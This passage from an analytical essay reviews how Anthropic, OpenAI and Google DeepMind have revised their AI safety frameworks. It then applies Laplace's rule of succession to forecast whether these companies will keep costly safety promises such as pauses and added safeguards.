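| Google DeepMind, February 2025: approved safety case before general release of a model at a threshold | A more consistent procedure | Tighter | The company approves its own case |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: may wait for others before adopting safeguards | They protect society only if everyone uses them | Looser | It may only admit what was already true |
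| Google DeepMind, September 2025: new threshold for manipulation, and reviews before some large internal uses | These can also cause severe harm | Tighter | The manipulation threshold is exploratory |

Eight changes loosen the commitments, six tighten them and one is neutral. These totals depend on which changes count as important, and another reader could easily find more tightening than loosening. The kinds of change are more informative than the totals. Most of the tighter changes require the company to write or review something, while most of the looser ones remove or weaken a rule that could have delayed a model or made it more expensive to release.

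Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and they have good reason to revise them. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, so some of the first rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic's original policy required its tests to leave a safety margin, so that a model could grow sixfold before it reached a dangerous level. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates, which loosened the rule but removed a demand for precision that nobody could meet.

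The change to the insider rule is harder to defend as learning, because it came just as the standard took effect. The financial promise is the most troubling case. Anthropic had said it would manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", which would have been useful preparation whatever competitors did. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) points out that no other company had made such a promise. Anthropic's later commitments to buy computing power make a long pause much harder to afford.

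Revising a promise is therefore different from breaking it. The forecast below still counts withdrawn promises as not kept, because a company's thoughtful reason for withdrawing a promise doesn't help the people who relied on it.

### A worked forecast

The reference class for this forecast is promises by Anthropic and OpenAI that required a lot of money, computing power, access or delay.

| Promise | Outcome | Reason to doubt the marking |
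|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger protections for a model that may help with biological weapons | Kept with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 | The filters did not run on contractor platforms for almost a year |
| OpenAI: safeguards for a model at the High level in biology | Kept in 2025 | OpenAI judged them sufficient itself |
| OpenAI: stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level | Kept with Astra in 2026 | OpenAI judged these too |
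| OpenAI: 20% of the computing power it had secured for the Superalignment team | Not kept, since it disbanded the team within a year | It later promised 20% for safety in general |
| OpenAI: "employee-like access" for outside evaluators | Not kept so far | It says access will grow |
| Anthropic: financial planning for a pause | Withdrawn | It may have planned without saying so |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards were not ready | Withdrawn | It says the need never arose |

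The companies kept three of the seven promises, or 43%. That share is a poor forecast with so few cases, and if they had kept all seven, it would imply that they were certain to keep the next one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimated chance that the companies keep the next promise is then (3 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 44%. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, and the imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

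The answer changes a lot with the class.

| Class | Kept | Chance that the next one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to pause or to prepare for a pause | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| All seven costly promises | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Parts of the White House commitments with public evidence | 256 of 480 | 53% |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework | 12 of 20 | 59% |
| Promises to add safeguards after a company's own tests | 3 of 3 | 80% |

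The RSPB's figures would suggest roughly 36%, the share of schemes that did not do poorly on their targets.

The 44% estimate for the seven promises also depends on single judgments. It falls to 33% if the gap in Anthropic's filters means that the company broke its promise about biological weapons. It rises to 56% if OpenAI's evaluators have enough access for its promise to count as kept. It is 50% if we leave out the pause because Anthropic never faced that choice. Even if every judgment is right, with only seven cases the 90% range for the underlying rate is about 19% to 71%.

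Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model while it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The closest class would suggest a 25% chance that the company would delay instead of changing the rule. The chance may be higher because the delay would end when competitors caught up, so Anthropic would give up less than it might have under the old pause. It also held back models in November when it had no such duty. The chance may be lower because new shareholders could press the company not to delay, and the board can change the policy. An estimate of about 40% seems reasonable, though any figure between 25% and 60% is defensible.

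The initial estimate is an 80% chance that OpenAI will keep its next promise to add safeguards after its own tests. That should probably come down to about 70%, because all three past successes rest largely on the companies' own judgment. These forecasts depend more on the type of promise than on which company makes it.

### Where the method is weak

Laplace's rule treats the cases as independent and similar, but these are neither. All seven promises come from two companies, and the pause and the financial planning for it were part of the same policy. Broken promises also get more news coverage than kept ones, which skews the sample, and untested promises are missing from it.

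None of the comparisons is close. Chemical companies were not racing to build a technology that each believed could decide its future, and their emissions were much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. As a counterexample, leading biologists called in 1974 for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers largely observed it until they had agreed on safety rules. They were mostly academics who depended on public funding and had little money at stake, so their example shows that a voluntary pause can work but is weak evidence of how companies with investors would behave.

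The count also leaves out restraint that nobody promised, such as Anthropic's November delay and Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. A forecaster who looked only at promises would have had no reason to expect either.

A better way to predict a company's conduct would be to count how often it had good reason to hold a model back and how often it did so. Outsiders mostly hear about the delays that companies announce. If companies reported each year how often their safety staff recommended a delay and how often executives agreed, forecasters could also count unannounced delays and the times executives rejected the recommendation.
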